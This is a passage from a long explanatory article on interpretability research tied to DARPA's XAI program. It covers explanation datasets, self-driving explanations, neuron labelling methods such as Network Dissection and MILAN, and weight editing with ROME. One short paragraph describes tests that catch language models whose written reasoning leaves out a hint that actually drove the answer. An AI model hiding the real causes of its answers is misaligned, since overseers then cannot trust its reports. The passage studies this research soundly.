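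The researchers needed examples of people justifying answers, which ordinary image captions do not provide. For the first data set, VQA-X, they chose questions that earlier annotators had judged too hard for children under nine. They avoided questions like "What is the color of the banana?", because it is hard to say why a banana is yellow. They also used pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers, so that a model could not do well by memorising one reason per question. Each annotator saw the image, question and answer, and wrote what should follow the word "because" (*Attentive Explanations*, 2017). The final set has 41,817 explanations for 32,886 question-answer pairs.

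The second, ACT-X, covers 397 activities in 18,030 still images from YouTube videos. Annotators had to complete the sentence "I can tell the person is doing [activity] because" with at least ten words, without naming the activity again. For a sample of images in both sets, other annotators outlined the regions that best justified the answer. Park and colleagues used these outlines only for testing, so the model had to learn where to point from the written explanations alone.

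The model answers first and explains afterwards. One network computes the answer from the image and the question, using an attention map of its own. The explanation network then takes the image, the question and the answer, and computes a second attention map with weights αₙₘ over a 14 × 14 grid. This second map is what the user sees. The network combines the weighted image features with the question q and the answer a:

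f = (W₁ Σₙₘ αₙₘhₙₘ + b₁) ⊙ (W₂q + b₂) ⊙ a

Here ⊙ again multiplies entry by entry, and the W and b terms are learned. A recurrent network turns f into a sentence, generating each word based on the words before it. The answer has to be an input because the same picture can call for different reasons. In one example, the question was whether the people in a photograph could arrest someone, and the answer was yes. The explanation, that they were Vancouver police, makes sense only given the question and answer.

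Park and colleagues asked judges to compare the generated sentences with human ones for 1,000 test cases from each data set, all of which the model had answered correctly. In a separate test, people saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer, and guessed whether the model had been right. The model had been right in half of these cases.

| Version | Rated at least as good as a human explanation, VQA-X | Same, ACT-X | People's accuracy in guessing whether the model was right, VQA-X | Same, ACT-X |
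|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | n/a | n/a | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Trained on image descriptions | 34.5% | 22.9% | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Trained on explanations, without attention | 40.1% | 21.4% | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Full model | 45.1% | 38.2% | 70.0% | 80.5% |

Training on real explanations and adding attention both helped the full model. The guessing results look impressive partly because the model's answer was hidden, which made the explanation unusually valuable. When the model wrongly labelled an activity "vacuuming", its map marked an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner and its text justified vacuuming. Anyone who knew the correct activity could tell from this that the model was wrong. In normal use, the screen would already show the answer "vacuuming", so the text would add much less.

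Park and colleagues reasonably treated such cases as a good sign, because the explanation was consistent with the answer. That consistency can help a person spot an error, but it also shows that the generator will justify whatever answer it receives. Park and colleagues describe the justification as post hoc.

Their pointing results show the gap between plausible and faithful explanations most clearly. They compared two attention maps, one from the answering network and one from the explanation, with regions that people had outlined. On ACT-X, the rank correlation was 0.01 for the answering network's map and 0.39 for the explanation's. On VQA-X, the figures were 0.22 and 0.34. Park and colleagues presented this as an improvement in pointing, which it is for a user who wants to find the evidence in a photograph. But the explanation pointed to sensible evidence that the answering network's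 attention had not singled out. Agreement with human judgement therefore can't show that the explanations were faithful, although the mismatch doesn't prove they were unfaithful, because attention is an imperfect record of what the network used.

The VQA-X data set outlasted the original model. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) still described it in detail among existing VQA data sets, although a description is weaker evidence of influence than use in an experiment.

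### Comparing explanations for rival answers

The BBN team used VQA-X to build a system that uses explanations to help choose an answer, rather than explaining the answer afterward. In the system Ferguson and colleagues describe, an existing VQA model first produces several likely answers. For each one, the system retrieves the most supportive human explanations from the training data and uses them to help write new explanations for the current question. A trained component then scores how well each explanation supports its answer, given the image and question. The system chooses its final answer using both these scores and the VQA model's original probabilities.

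In one example, the base model had too little confidence in the correct answer, "yes", but the explanations for "yes" fit better, so the system changed its answer. Accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points with the base model UpDn and by 1.2 points with LXMERT, a stronger transformer model. The team thought LXMERT's representations were already better and so harder to improve. Judges rated the system's explanations at least as good as human ones 55.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the team's previous system.

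This makes the text more likely to be faithful than a justification written after the decision, because changing the text can change the answer. But the original probabilities also affect the answer, and the text does not explain them. The scoring component might also respond to a familiar word rather than the stated reason. As with HINT, some of the gain might come from the extra human data. A comparison with fluent but irrelevant explanations would show how much the content of the explanations mattered.

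### Explaining a driving decision

Berkeley researchers, funded by the XAI program and Berkeley DeepDrive, tried to tie a self-driving car's explanations to the network that made its decisions. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes rationalisations, which justify behaviour after the fact, from introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state. A rationalisation might make passengers more willing to accept a self-driving car, but it is less useful for predicting what the car will do next.

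The BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation) data set was built from 6,984 dashcam videos, about 77 hours of driving by people. Annotators who knew US driving rules watched each video as if they were driving instructors. They marked the start and end of each action, over 26,000 in all, and entered what the driver was doing and why in separate boxes. For example, the car was moving left because a school bus had stopped ahead. Even these human explanations are rationalisations, because the annotators could only infer the driver's reasons from the video. Nobody could write down how the neural network that would later imitate the driver reached its decisions.

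That network, the controller, takes the four latest video frames and sensor readings such as speed, and predicts acceleration and change of course. It puts attention weights αᶜ on a 12 × 20 grid of image positions. The researchers could make the attention maps more concentrated by penalising weights that were spread out, but this made the predictions of acceleration less accurate. The mean error rose from 2.29 m/s² with no penalty to 2.68 with a moderate penalty and 5.02 with the strongest.

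After training the controller, Kim and colleagues froze it and trained a second network to write the descriptions and explanations. They compared three ways of connecting the two:

- With strong alignment, the text generator receives the image features exactly as the controller's attention has weighted them.
- With weak alignment, the generator has its own attention map αʲ but pays a penalty during training when it departs from the controller's map.
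- With rationalisation, the generator has its own map and no penalty.

The penalty for weak alignment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of weights is from another. The researchers added it up over all the frames t and grid positions i:

penalty = λ Σₜ Σᵢ αᶜₜᵢ (log αᶜₜᵢ − log αʲₜᵢ)

The penalty is zero if the maps are identical. It grows fastest where the controller puts a high weight on a region, such as a traffic light, that the generator ignores. The constant λ sets how much the penalty matters compared with writing a good sentence. In all three versions, the generator also receives the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course.

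In one video, the controller's attention covered the vehicle in front. The aligned versions generated the explanation that the car ahead was moving slowly, while the rationalisation was that the car was turning right. On CIDEr-D, a measure of word overlap with human explanations, the best weakly aligned version scored 69.5, the best strongly aligned one 66.1 and the rationalisation 62.0.

Human judges found less difference. Across 250 video segments, they accepted 66.0% of the explanations from weak alignment, 62.4% of those from strong alignment and 64.0% of the rationalisations. The gap between weak alignment and rationalisation is five segments, too few to rank them with confidence. Strong alignment came last, although it has the closest link to the controller. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to places where something important, such as a stop sign, could appear,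 and that this confuses the text generator.

Both tests scored agreement with human observers, so neither measured faithfulness. Alignment makes the sentence more likely to concern the right part of the scene, but one region can contain both a red light and a stopped car, and the generator might mention the one that had no effect. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that some highly weighted regions might not affect the controller. In earlier work, two of them had removed such regions by testing their effect on the output, which cut the highlighted area by about 60%, but the group left this step for future research. A direct test of a sentence that mentions the red light would be to edit the light out of the video and see whether the controller still brakes.

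XAITK's *Explainable AI self-driving controller* offered BDD-X as a benchmark for later explanation systems. According to *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a systematic review, researchers built BDD-OIA from complicated BDD-X scenes and added new explanations that focus on the objects influencing a decision. Others then added explanations about the surrounding environment to BDD-OIA, but did not demonstrate that these helped. The review also reports an evaluation in which people found object-level explanations more persuasive than pixel-level ones. The review thus documents reuse of the program's data, but the original limitation remains, because an explanation can persuade a passenger without describing the controller correctly.

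### Taking advice

If a driving system can connect words to its actions, a person might be able to change those actions with words. Kim, Misu and colleagues began this work with researchers at Honda in *Grounding Human-To-Vehicle Advice for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019). They trained a controller that accepts advice about what to do or where to attend, and shifts its attention accordingly. A controller that only imitates recorded driving can fail in situations unlike its training data, and advice can supply some of the missing knowledge.

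The Berkeley group went further in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020), which compared its approach to the way people learn both by practising and by studying the rules of the road. The system learns to summarise what is in view and predict a suitable action. On seeing a pedestrian crossing, for example, it might predict that the car should stop. The advice shapes training, so the system learns the link between observation and action, and a passenger does not need to repeat the advice at every crossing.

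Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2021) reported in *Toward explainable and advisable model for self-driving cars* that training with advice matched or outperformed earlier methods at predicting the controls and generating explanations. They tested it on BDD-X and displayed attention over whole objects, which is easier to read than a blurred patch. In his slides for DARPA, Turek went further, claiming that advice made self-driving cars safer and increased users' trust significantly more than explanations alone, but he gave no figures for either claim. Predicting what a human driver did in a recorded video is only indirect evidence of safety, because the system's mistakes never change what happens next on the road.

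Giving the controller advice partly tests whether words affect its behaviour. If a person tells it to watch for pedestrians and it then brakes earlier for them, the advice has had an effect. But the controller's explanation of a particular decision could still leave out the real cause.

### Written reasoning in language models

The same problem arises with language models that write out their reasoning before giving an answer. Park and colleagues' generator received a finished answer and wrote a reason for it, whereas a language model's written steps become part of the input from which it computes the answer, so they can affect the result. But the steps can also sound plausible when the model would have reached the same answer without them.

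One way to test whether a model's written reasoning includes the causes of its answer is to add a misleading hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B but the hint doesn't appear in its written reasoning, the reasoning omits a cause of the answer. Another test is to change a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Both tests change one thing and check the effect, as editing the red light out of a driving video does, but this similarity doesn't show that research on language models' reasoning descends from the XAI program.

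## Can a single neuron be given a meaning?

The MIT members of the Raytheon BBN team looked inside the network they wanted to explain and tried to give its units names such as "lamp" or "snow". When a second network generates the explanation instead, the explanation may contain sensible reasons that the first network did not use.

### Network Dissection

The method needs pictures in which people have already marked what is where. Bau and colleagues merged several existing data sets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects and parts of objects. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. To name a unit, one then proceeds as follows:

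1. Run every Broden image through the trained network and record the unit's activation map, which is the grid of values it outputs.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole data set.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold. Call this mask M.
4. For each concept, compare M with the region L that people labelled. The measure is intersection over union, as in D-RISE, but added up over all the images: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.
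5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, as long as it is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's masks cover 10,000 pixels in total, people labelled 6,000 pixels "lamp", and 2,000 pixels are in both. The union is 10,000 + 6,000 − 2,000 = 14,000 pixels, so the IoU is 2,000 / 14,000, or about 0.14. Suppose another 5,000 of the unit's pixels fall on ceilings, which cover 150,000 pixels in the data set. That union is 155,000 pixels, so the IoU is only about 0.03. The unit gets the name "lamp", although more of its mask lies on ceilings, because the mask covers only a small part of the total ceiling area.

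The cut-off is low. If the mask and the concept each covered 10,000 pixels, an overlap of about 770 would be enough, so more than 90% of the unit's mask would lie on something else. A random mask would overlap the concept by only about 50 pixels, though, so an overlap of 770 is unlikely to be chance. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes how many units get names but not which networks have the most named units.

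Crowd workers checked the method's names for units in AlexNet, an early image network, trained here to recognise places. For each unit, a worker saw 15 images, with the regions that activated the unit most strongly highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, people could agree on a meaning for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, the workers accepted 71% of the method's names and 91% of names that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method did worse there partly because it can only use names from Broden, which had few suitable words for simple patterns.

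A more basic worry was that individual units might be no easier to interpret than random mixtures of them, as researchers had reported in 2013. Bau and colleagues tested this by using a rotation to replace AlexNet's 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. A rotation loses no information, so later layers can undo it and the network can give the same answers. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned concepts with individual units far more than chance would explain, even though the network could have been just as accurate without this alignment.

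The names given to units depend on what the network learned to do. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* tracked units as a network trained to recognise objects was retrained to recognise places. One unit that had responded to white dogs ended up responding to waterfalls.

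### Switching units off and on

Overlap is only a correlation, so a unit could respond to trees without affecting how the network handles them. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested whether units had such an effect in generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into a picture, and a second network trained to distinguish generated pictures from real photographs. Training the two against each other makes the pictures more realistic and requires no object labels.

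The generated pictures had no human labels, so the researchers outlined the objects with a segmentation model, a program that assigns each pixel to a type of object. They then calculated overlaps much as before. One unit in a generator of dining-room pictures matched tables of different colours, materials and shapes, with an IoU of 0.34.

Next they intervened. To switch a set of units off, they fixed the units' outputs at 0 and let the rest of the generator run as usual. To switch the units on, they fixed the outputs at a high constant. The average causal effect on a concept c is

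δ = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

where x_on and x_off are the pictures with the units on and off, s_c is 1 at pixels where the segmentation model finds the concept and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over pictures and positions. If trees cover 30% of the average picture with the units on and 12% with them off, the difference is 0.18. The researchers divided this by the concept's usual share of the picture so that they could compare rare objects with common ones. If trees usually cover 20%, the effect is 0.9.

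Most objects depended on several units, and a layer of 512 units has too many possible sets to try them all. The researchers therefore gave each unit a setting from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (force it fully), adjusted all the settings together to increase the effect, and added a penalty to keep them small. They then chose the units with the highest settings as the set.

In a network that generates images of conference rooms, switching off 20 units associated with people, curtains or windows removed most of that object from the images. Doing the same for tables and chairs shrank them but rarely removed them. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network had learned which objects a type of room must have.

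Switching on 20 door units in pictures of churches added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited each one. The same units did not add doors to the sky or a tree, so later layers can cancel a unit's effect where it would make no sense. A one-word name such as "door" leaves out how the unit's effect depends on the surroundings.

The researchers also found units that caused visible flaws. Picking out 20 of them by eye took about ten minutes. After they switched these off, crowd workers preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4% of the time. Switching off 20 random units gave 49.9%, about what chance would give.

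### The 2020 study of individual units

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) combined the two steps in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They compared the units of a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene with 1,825 concepts from a segmentation model. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 types of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several units often matched the same concept.

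One unit matched aeroplanes, although the training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane". Its IoU was only 0.09, but the researchers could still tell aeroplanes from other objects in a separate data set with 85.6% accuracy by checking whether the unit's strongest response exceeded a threshold. Guessing would give 50%.

They then removed units by setting them to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes:

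| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The pattern was similar for the other scenes. Removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points.

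Other researchers had earlier found that removing units selective for one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other units, which suggested that selective units were unimportant. The MIT group examined this question in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). The ski resort results show how a small set of units can be vital for one class but barely affect overall accuracy, since ski resorts are only one of 365 scene classes.

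In a generator of church pictures, removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area of trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. But almost half of the tree area remained, so other units must also have contributed. Similarly, one unit in a kitchen generator matched windows, yet the generator often drew windows when that unit was inactive.

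The experiments are good evidence that the units affect the network's performance, but weaker evidence that their names are right. Removing a unit named "snow" will make the network worse at recognising ski resorts even if the unit also responds to white sand. Testing the name would require showing the network pictures of white sand and checking whether the unit responds.

The XAI program helped pay for the experiments that switched units off and on in generators and scene classifiers, as the acknowledgements in *GAN Dissection* and the PNAS study show. The PNAS study cites the same contract number that Ferguson and colleagues give for the BBN team. The program had no part in inventing Network Dissection, and the April 2017 paper does not list the program as a sponsor.

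### From a fixed list to free descriptions

A fixed list can't describe a unit that responds to grass only when there are animals nearby. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which David Bau and Antonio Torralba co-wrote, introduced MILAN, a method that describes each unit with a phrase. MILAN finds the image regions that activate a unit most in the same way as Network Dissection, and uses the top 15 images. In place of Broden, it uses a captioning model trained on descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks, with three people describing each unit.

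Captioning models tend to prefer vague phrases, which are rarely wrong. MILAN therefore scores a description d of a unit's top regions E by

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe those regions with d, p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all, and λ is 0.2. Suppose "animals" has p(d | E) = 0.10 and p(d) = 0.05, while "grass near animals" has 0.08 and 0.0001. With natural logarithms, the scores are −1.70 and −0.68, so the more specific phrase is chosen.

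On networks left out of its training, MILAN's descriptions matched human descriptions better than Network Dissection's did. For AlexNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.38 on a measure of similarity in meaning, and Network Dissection scored 0.24. But MILAN can make strange mistakes. It labeled one unit "noodle dishes", while people described the unit as responding to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects.

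The researchers used MILAN to check whether blurring the faces in training photographs stops a network from learning to detect faces. It found 213 face units across a group of networks trained on ordinary photographs, and 142 across networks of the same designs trained on photographs with blurred faces. Some of the 142 seemed to respond mainly to women's or Asian people's faces. SAIL-ON, a different DARPA program, partly funded MILAN, so its link to XAI is that two members of the BBN team continued the same line of work.

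In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) at the University of California San Diego also tried to name every unit, but without labelled regions or human descriptions. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. For each of many unlabelled images, they recorded the unit's average activation and CLIP's score for each of 20,000 common English words. The unit gets the word whose scores best follow its activations across the images. For example, if a unit responds strongly to a beach and a harbour but weakly to a kitchen, "sea" should fit better than "oven".

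CLIP-Dissect is fast, taking four minutes for five layers of a ResNet-50. Its word list can be changed without collecting new labels, whereas MILAN depends on its own set of human descriptions, a limitation *CoSy* (2024) also notes. Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the final layer of a scene classifier, where each unit's correct name is its class. With Broden's concepts as the word list, it found the exact name for 58% of the units they could check, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. In hidden layers, where no correct answer exists, they judged its descriptions a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units.

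The faster method averages a unit's activation over the whole image, so it discards the activation's position, which Network Dissection used. It might therefore name a unit that responds to grass "cow" if grass and cows usually appear together.

In May 2023, OpenAI researchers used one language model, GPT-4, to describe the neurons of an older and smaller one, GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activation at each word or part of a word and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions followed the real values. Most descriptions scored poorly. MILAN also starts from the inputs that activate a neuron most, but that similarity doesn't show that OpenAI took the approach from MIT. Scoring by prediction was an improvement because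 a description that merely sounds right will predict activations poorly on new text.

### Agents that run experiments

These image methods all describe a unit from a fixed set of pictures. If every picture that activates a unit contains a red bus, they can't show whether the unit responds to red things or to buses. The MIT group's next tool, MAIA (a multimodal automated interpretability agent), came out in 2024. It is a language model that can look at images and write programs. Like the earlier methods, it starts from the images that activate a unit most, but it can also generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the unit's response to each. For the bus unit, it could generate a blue bus and a red car.

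Torralba is one of *MAIA*'s authors, according to the citation in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). The same article cites FIND, a 2023 benchmark for such methods, whose authors include Torralba and Bau.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduced SAIA, an agent built on MAIA's interface that looks for visual attributes a model relies on. SAIA can write its experiments as free-form code and reuse earlier results. It can also run on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas MAIA's original code used a version of GPT-4.

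### Units with several meanings

The main objection to naming units is that many of them respond to several unrelated things. The MILAN researchers found one that responded to dog faces and cupcakes, and MILAN's description left out the cupcakes. In 2017, Bau and colleagues had reported units that responded to both horses and dogs, or to both white ellipsoids and jets. Network Dissection reports only the best match, so its output would leave out the second meaning.

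The MILAN researchers found some evidence that units with more than one meaning matter less to a classifier. Removing units whose MILAN descriptions contained very different words reduced the classifier's accuracy less than removing random units. But a description can miss one of a unit's meanings, so the test may have overlooked many of these units.

Researchers responded by naming directions instead of units. A direction is a weighted sum of several units. Suppose two units have the values 3 and 1 for a dog, and 3 and 3 for a cupcake. Both units respond to both things, but some weighted sums of them respond to only one. The first value minus the second is 2 for the dog and 0 for the cupcake. Three times the second, minus the first, is 0 for the dog and 6 for the cupcake.

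This is compatible with the rotation test, in which units were easier to name than random directions. A well-chosen direction could be even easier to name. Bau and colleagues expected that a concept would often correspond to a combination of units.

The right directions are hard to find. Some methods start with a concept and look for a direction that fits it. A sparse autoencoder finds many directions at once without being given any concepts. It is a second network, trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. This limit tends to make the features separate things that individual units mix together.

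Researchers now assign meanings to more than single neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any part of a network that can have an independent meaning and produces a single number for each input. This includes neurons, channels, directions and the features of sparse autoencoders, so methods for describing neurons carry over to features with little change.

Three papers from 2026 illustrate this:

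- *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies an agent to a language model. The agent runs sets of prompts, such as French and German ones, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that mark each set, and then writes and tests explanations of them. Like Network Dissection, it starts from known categories, but it looks for learned features instead of neurons.
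- *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) has a model describe each feature from up to five of the inputs that activate it most. The model then judges whether the description fits other inputs, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random. Adding heat maps to the inputs typically raised the F1 score by about 0.2 in early results. The random examples make this a fairly easy test, since "animals" would probably pass for a feature that responds only to dogs.
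- *AnyBottle* (2026), from October, uses MAIA to label visual concepts, including those from sparse autoencoders. It shortens the instructions for smaller models and makes the agent settle on a description after 25 rounds of experiments. This is documented reuse of the MIT group's work, but of a tool that came out three years after the XAI program ended.

A feature that is easy to name may still have little effect on the network's output. The sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce the layer's activations, and it can do this with features that later layers hardly use. To find out which features matter, researchers have to switch them on or off and measure how the output changes, as *GAN Dissection* did with units.

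## Can a person edit what a network has learned?

Switching off a unit affects everything the unit contributes to. The MIT members of the BBN team looked for a narrower change that would replace one thing a network had learned and leave the rest alone. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, made such changes to networks that generate pictures. In one example, they edited a generator of church pictures so that trees grew out of the towers. Because they had changed the network's weights rather than an individual picture, the trees appeared in every suitable picture it generated afterwards.

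Ferguson and colleagues present this as part of their XAI project, and the acknowledgements support that claim by listing the BBN team's contract, FA8750-18-C-0004. The acknowledgements also list the SAIL-ON program, two National Science Foundation (NSF) grants and donated hardware from NVIDIA.

### A layer as a memory

A simple layer multiplies its input k by a matrix of weights W to get an output v = Wk. This can be thought of as a lookup, where k is the key and v is the value stored under it. In a picture generator, a key is the list of features at one position, and similar keys occur at similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers. The value is a small patch of features from which later layers draw an object. Bau and colleagues describe one layer in which each key has 512 numbers and each value has 2,304.

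Researchers had described matrices as memories of this kind since 1972. The new step was to change one stored pair in a trained generator. Suppose the key k\* should now return the value v\*. The new matrix W₁ has to satisfy W₁k\* = v\* exactly, while keeping the total squared error over the other stored pairs as small as possible. The solution is

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

where W₀ is the original matrix. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys, so it records how large the keys are and how their entries vary together. Λ is a column of numbers that makes the new pair come out right:

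Λ = (v\* − W₀k\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so each of its rows is a multiple of that row. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one.

In two dimensions, let W₀ be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that every key returns itself. Let the entries of the keys be uncorrelated and equally large, so that C is also the identity. We want the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1). The difference v\* − W₀k\* is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the divisor is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W₀ gives

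W₁ = [0 0; 1 1]

with a semicolon between the rows. The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as we wanted. The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), so the edit has not affected it.

An edit can also change what other keys return. Suppose the two entries tend to rise together, so that C has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The same edit now gives W₁ = [0 0.5; 1 0.5]. The key (1, 0) still returns (0, 1), but (0, 1) now returns (0.5, 0.5). The formula keeps the average error low, but the output for an individual key can still change.

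The layers of a real generator also include steps that are not simple multiplications, so Bau and colleagues computed the direction C⁻¹k\* from the formula and then searched for the Λ that brought the layer's output closest to the target.

### Copy, paste and context

The team built an interface that let novices make these edits without any mathematics. For example, a user brushes over a rider's helmet in one generated picture and pastes it onto a horse's head in another. The copied region supplies the value, and the paste location supplies the key. The user then marks a few more horses' heads to show how widely the change should apply. After about eight seconds on one graphics processor, the model generates horses wearing hats.

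To test the method, Bau and colleagues edited a face generator to replace closed lips with open smiles, and generated 10,000 faces. They compared the results with Neural Best-Buddies, a method that finds matching points in two pictures and copies the edited region from one to the other. Crowd workers judged 1,000 pairs and found the edited model's face more realistic 90.2% of the time.

| Method | Faces that a classifier labelled as smiling | Unwanted change outside the mouth (lower is better) | Judged more realistic than the team's method |
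|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.37% | n/a | 50.9% |
| Team's method | 84.37% | 0.04 | n/a |
| Same layer, any direction of change allowed | 90.94% | 0.30 | 6.8% |
| Neural Best-Buddies, direct copying | 94.81% | 0.32 | 9.8% |

The 90.2% measures how realistic the faces looked, not how often the edit added a smile. The team's method raised the share of smiling faces by 6 percentage points and the rival method raised it by 16, and a smaller change is less likely to look wrong. The original model, which made no change, did about as well on realism as the edited one. The third row is better evidence for the formula, because without the limit on direction, the edit produced more smiles but altered much more of the face.

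The method did better at replacing church domes with spires. It correctly changed 92% of the dome pixels, compared with 70% for the rival, and workers again found its pictures more realistic.

A test on watermarks compared the new method, a rank-one edit, with switching off units. Out of 1,000 pictures from the church generator, 64 had text in the middle and 26 had text at the bottom, probably because the training data included stock photographs. Switching off 30 text units removed all the text from the middle but left 6 watermarks at the bottom. Switching off 60 units left 4 and began to distort the buildings. The rank-one edit removed all the watermarks and changed little else. This fits the view that a concept often corresponds to a direction rather than a set of units.

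Bau and colleagues also reversed a relationship between objects in a network that generates kitchen images. The network had learned to draw brighter reflections on tables when the room had bright windows. After an edit based on 15 pairs of scenes, adding windows made the reflections dimmer. Editing can also show how a network has organised what it learned. According to Ferguson and colleagues, changing one rule in a face generator could alter children's faces without altering adults', so the network must have stored the two separately.

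### Facts in a language model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied the formula to language models in a method called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. If a model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", ROME can change its weights so that it answers "Paris".

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Every layer adds the outputs of two components to these numbers: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies by one matrix, applies a fixed function and multiplies by a second matrix. ROME treats this second matrix as the memory.

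To decide which of the model's many MLPs to edit, Meng and colleagues used a procedure called causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and a program records the numbers at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the tokens "Space Needle" at the start, so the model usually gets the city wrong.
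3. In the restored run, the program adds the same noise but puts back the clean numbers at one token and one layer.

If the probability of "Seattle" is 0.92 in the clean run, 0.01 in the corrupted run and 0.41 in the restored run, the effect of the restored numbers is 0.41 minus 0.01, or 0.40. Repeating the restored run for each token and layer maps where the model carries information about the fact.

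The researchers averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the numbers at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At this token, the effect of the MLPs peaked at 6.6 points and that of attention at 1.6. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading the subject's name. They used the averaged maps to choose one middle layer for each model, and did not trace each fact anew before editing it.

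The edit itself also has three steps:

1. Find the key. A program puts the subject's name after 50 short random pieces of text, records what enters the second matrix at the last token of the name, and averages the results.
2. Find the value. The program searches for an MLP output that would make the model answer "Paris". It also penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model continues to treat the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.
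3. Apply the formula for W₁, with C estimated from Wikipedia text.

Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for testing edits. An edit should survive rewording, and it should not spread to similar subjects. They compared ROME with ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new fact), with fine-tuning that limits how far each weight can move, and with MEND, which trains a second network to work out the changes. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 edits:

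| Method | New fact more probable than the true one | Same, with the prompt reworded | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Limited fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Every editing method could make the model repeat the new fact, but only ROME did well in all three columns. When the researchers edited the model to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, ROME didn't change the field the model gave for Robert Millikan, another physicist, while MEND made the model describe Millikan as a medical scientist too.

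ROME appeared in February 2022, after the XAI program had ended. According to its acknowledgements, BBN's XAI contract (FA8750-18-C-0004) and a SAIL-ON contract supported Kevin Meng and David Bau, two of its authors. Meng and colleagues also thank Antonio Torralba, Martin Wattenberg and Bill Ferguson for discussions, financial support and encouragement. Ferguson was the principal investigator of the BBN project, according to Defence Online (2018). Meng, Bau and Yonatan Belinkov also had an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder.

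ROME descends from the program in two documented ways. The contract supported two of its inventors, and the method reuses the formula from the 2020 paper.

### Does tracing find the right layer?

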